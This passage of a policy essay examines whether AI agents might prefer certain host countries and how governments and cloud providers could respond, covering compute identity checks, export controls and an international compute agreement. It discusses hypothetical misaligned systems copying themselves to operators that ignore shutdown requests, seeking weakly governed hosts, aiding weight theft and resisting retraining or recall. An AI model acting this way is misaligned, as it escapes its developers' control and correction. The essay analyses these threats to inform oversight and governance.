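The distinction is harder to draw when an agent pays for its own computing, as agents on the iLands platform do. Suppose an owner gives an agent a cloud account, tells it to expand the business and lets it reinvest what it earns. The agent compares the two countries and moves to the one with 30 percent growth. If every agent in the first country did this, none might be left there within weeks, whereas selection alone would take ten years to bring the second country's share to 84 percent. A sudden shift therefore suggests that somebody chose it. But the owner's instruction explains the choice, as it did for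 the agent that moved a workload to Oregon to save money.

Now suppose the owner reviews the accounts every year, closes the agents that grew least and copies the ones that grew most. After several rounds, most of the remaining agents will be ones that chose the second country. Some may have worked out each time that it was more profitable, while others may always go there without comparing. The owner couldn't tell the two kinds apart from the accounts as long as the second country stayed more profitable.

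The owner could distinguish agents that prefer a host country from agents that only follow profit by making the two countries equally profitable for a month, perhaps with a subsidy for the first. Agents that kept putting new copies in the second country would have a host preference, even though the owner's selection had helped to spread it.

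## What would a real preference change for governments and developers?

Most host preferences that an experiment might find would need no response. If an agent would pay 4 percent more to run in Norway, the extra expense to its user would be small. A preference would concern governments if it helped a dangerous system stay running, gave a state a reason to protect such a system, or led countries to weaken their rules to compete for AI. Each of these cases depends on an assumption that could easily be false.

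### A host that won't switch it off

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its systems is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals the developer didn't intend. As a last resort, the developer can switch it off. But that won't solve the problem if the system has already placed a copy with an operator that ignores the developer's requests. The copy would then have time to earn money and rent more servers.

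A misaligned system could also escape without caring where it went, but governments would find it easier to contain. Suppose one operator in 20 would ignore a request to shut down a runaway copy (an invented figure). An AI that placed three copies at random would have a 14 percent chance of reaching at least one such operator. If governments cut the share of uncooperative operators to one in 100, that chance would fall to 3 percent. The same crackdown would do much less to stop an AI that searched for uncooperative operators, because it would rely less on luck and need to find only one.

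*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) opens with a warning from the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman that global AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology". This is too pessimistic if copies of an AI system land in places at random, but about right if a system or a criminal looks for the place with the weakest governance.

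The danger depends most on whether some host can run the system well and will keep running it after the authorities object. A small model would have far more potential hosts than a very large one.

### A government that protects it

A government might knowingly host a runaway AI system. It could offer the system electricity, chips and a promise not to hand it over, in exchange for weapons research or cyberattacks.

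A government might not need to bargain, however. If it stole a model's weights, it could run the model itself and tell it what to do. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists theft of weights by foreign intelligence services among the risks of putting the most advanced data centres abroad. The model's preference would matter mainly if the model helped with the theft from inside, or did worse work for hosts it disliked.

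The other risks that Brookings describes don't require an AI to want anything either. A host country's law may let its government compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. If American developers came to depend on large data centres abroad, a host government could demand concessions during a diplomatic dispute, because moving the work elsewhere is slow and expensive. And no agreement with the host can guarantee the buildings' physical safety. Iran struck Amazon's data centres in March 2026, and water from the fire-suppression systems added to the damage.

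Brookings asks which work could go to which countries and on what conditions, and doesn't conclude that hosting abroad is unacceptable. It plans further papers on how likely and how severe the threats are. (Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, funds the project, and Google builds data centres.) A proven host preference would add a condition, because before sending a model's weights to a country, a developer would want to know whether the model tended to favour that country's operators over the developer's own. Such a model might resist a later order to bring its work home.

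A government would shelter a runaway system only if its officials believed they could control it, even though it had already acted against one owner. A cautious government might reasonably decide that the system would make a poor ally, while one that was losing a war might take the chance. Officials could be wrong about their ability to control the system, which would make a catastrophe more likely.

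### Countries that compete for AI

Abungu and colleagues argue that countries outside the United States, China and Europe could affect whether AI causes a global catastrophe. India has its own supercomputers, and Amazon and Microsoft have each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres there. Governments that badly want investment may offer developers land and tax breaks. If those governments came to see highly capable AI as essential to development, they might also enforce privacy and labour rules less strictly and support weaker international ones.

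Their evidence that such countries can change international rules comes from past negotiations. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, India insisted that rich countries should make the deepest cuts in emissions, and the final agreement asks them to take the lead. In 2001, developing countries won a declaration that made it easier for governments to license cheap copies of patented medicines. These precedents are encouraging for small and middle-sized states, but India was already the world's third-largest carbon emitter, so a climate agreement without it would have been much weaker. A country would have comparable influence over AI only if it hosted a lot of compute or if an agreement needed nearly everyone to join.

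The paper is about where people will train, adapt and regulate AI, and it doesn't claim that an AI would prefer one country to another. Countries could loosen their rules to attract companies even if no AI had a preference. Such a preference would make this competition worse only if AI systems controlled enough money, or enough decisions about where they run, to be worth attracting. That is a long way off if the agent selling newspaper articles for $75 is typical of agents that cover their own costs.

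Loosening the rules has also become riskier. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that the US government will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its November export controls, and may respond with import restrictions or stricter licensing. Exporters already need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore and Brazil, two of the countries Abungu and colleagues consider potentially influential. Holland & Knight notes an exception for certain American-related companies. A government trying to become an AI haven could face the same penalties if its lax rules let Chinese companies in.

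### Checking who rents the chips

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that cloud companies verify the identity of their largest customers, as banks do. A customer would have to prove that it is a registered company, name its directors and identify the people who own or control it. They add in a footnote that an AI agent might try to obtain compute to copy itself, so providers should make sure that whoever is renting is a legitimate legal entity.

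That test alone wouldn't be enough, because a company run by software can be a legitimate legal entity. The scheme could also ask for the date of birth, home address and government identification number of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. A company with no human in charge would have nobody to name, though it could pay someone to pose as the owner. Egan and Heim hoped that American ownership-reporting rules would help expose such arrangements, but the rules no longer cover companies formed in the United States.

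A bigger problem is that the scheme would miss small customers. It would apply to those using about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. At $10 an hour for each chip, the price in the Carnegie model of data-centre costs, an eight-chip server costs $80 an hour. An AI running one copy of itself would take

$50,000,000 ÷ $80 = 625,000 hours

or about 71 years, to spend that much. Newer chips do more for the same money, but even if they did ten times as much, it would take seven years. Egan and Heim set the threshold high on purpose, to catch developers training powerful new models without burdening everyone else, and they leave the running of finished models to later work.

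To catch a runaway copy, providers would have to check much smaller customers, which would cost more and intrude on more people. When the US government proposed making cloud companies collect the names, addresses and payment details of their foreign customers, the digital-rights group CDT objected in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that some of the disclosures would break an existing privacy law.

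Checks also work only if most good hosts carry them out. Egan and Heim expect some customers to split their orders between providers, as bank customers did to stay below a $10,000 reporting threshold, and others to move to countries with weaker rules. But renting out chips has one advantage over selling them. A cloud company can keep verifying a customer and cut off its access later, while a seller has little control over a chip once it has shipped, as Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*.

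The November rules include a limited identity check. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that chip suppliers must ask whether an overseas data centre serves companies from China or other restricted countries, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that some suppliers may also have to find out who their customers' customers are. That would help trace an AI that rented through a reseller. But an AI operating through an American or Kenyan company could answer every question about restricted countries honestly and still get its servers.

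The rules may change. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency responsible had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and had asked Congress for wider powers.

### Leaving nowhere else to go

A broader response would try to make sure that no country was willing or able to host a dangerous system. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit below the training compute of some models already in use. Governments would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The coalition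 would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence with less compute.

The agreement would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

If the plan worked, nobody would create a superintelligence that could look for a host. The plan would do less to contain a dangerous model that already existed. Sixteen H100s have 16 × 80 = 1,280 GB of memory, and the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needs 1,000 GB, so a cluster small enough to avoid monitoring could run a copy. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control running models too, and that this would be more invasive.

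The proposal assumes that the American and Chinese governments will come to fear superintelligence more than they fear losing the race to build it. It also assumes that each can check what the other is doing. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist yet. They name countries outside the agreement and secret government projects inside it as two of the main threats to its success. An AI system that sought out such hosts would increase both threats.

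They also disagree with Abungu and colleagues, at least in emphasis, about how to get other countries to join. Their governing council would start with two members, the United States and China, and they expect most other states to join in return for security and access to AI, or under pressure from sanctions. Abungu and colleagues warn that countries that have to fight for a voice will become suspicious and support any agreement only weakly. That warning matters more if AI systems do seek out uncooperative hosts, because one resentful government with a few servers could be enough to host them.

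### Giving it a reason to stay

Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property and make contracts would give a system something to lose by leaving. The proposal depends on the system valuing future trade, trusting the country to keep its word and being too weak to take what it wants. A system that cared only about avoiding retraining would gain little from money unless it could buy protection from retraining. If only some countries granted these rights, systems elsewhere could have another reason to move.

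### Could the effort be misdirected?

Nobody has shown that any AI has the kind of preference these measures would guard against. Officials who prepared for it might search for havens abroad and miss an unauthorised copy running in the developer's own data centre. They might also deny data centres to poorer countries because of a danger that turned out not to exist.

One reply is that people misuse AI too, so several of the measures would be worthwhile anyway. Criminals also look for operators that don't vet their customers, and the United States tightened its rules because of Chinese companies rather than runaway AI. Scher and colleagues say their agreement would also reduce misuse, mass unemployment and the risk of war, so someone who didn't worry about misalignment could still support it.

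Concern about Chinese companies renting hundreds of chips is a good reason for identity checks on large customers. Egan and Heim expect these checks to affect few companies, and the checks would be useful even if no AI ever tried to rent a server. But the same concern doesn't justify investigating everyone who rents eight chips.

The defence is weaker for the international agreement. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the other dangers, and misalignment is their main reason for proposing a halt that might last decades. The risk of misuse is no reason to give AI systems legal standing, which criminals might even exploit by hiding behind companies that software appeared to run.

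As a much cheaper first step, developers and cloud companies could record which operators an agent turned down as well as which it chose. The records would help investigators trace human misuse. If they showed that agents repeatedly chose operators with weak controls even when other servers were cheaper, governments would have a reason to extend identity checks to small customers.
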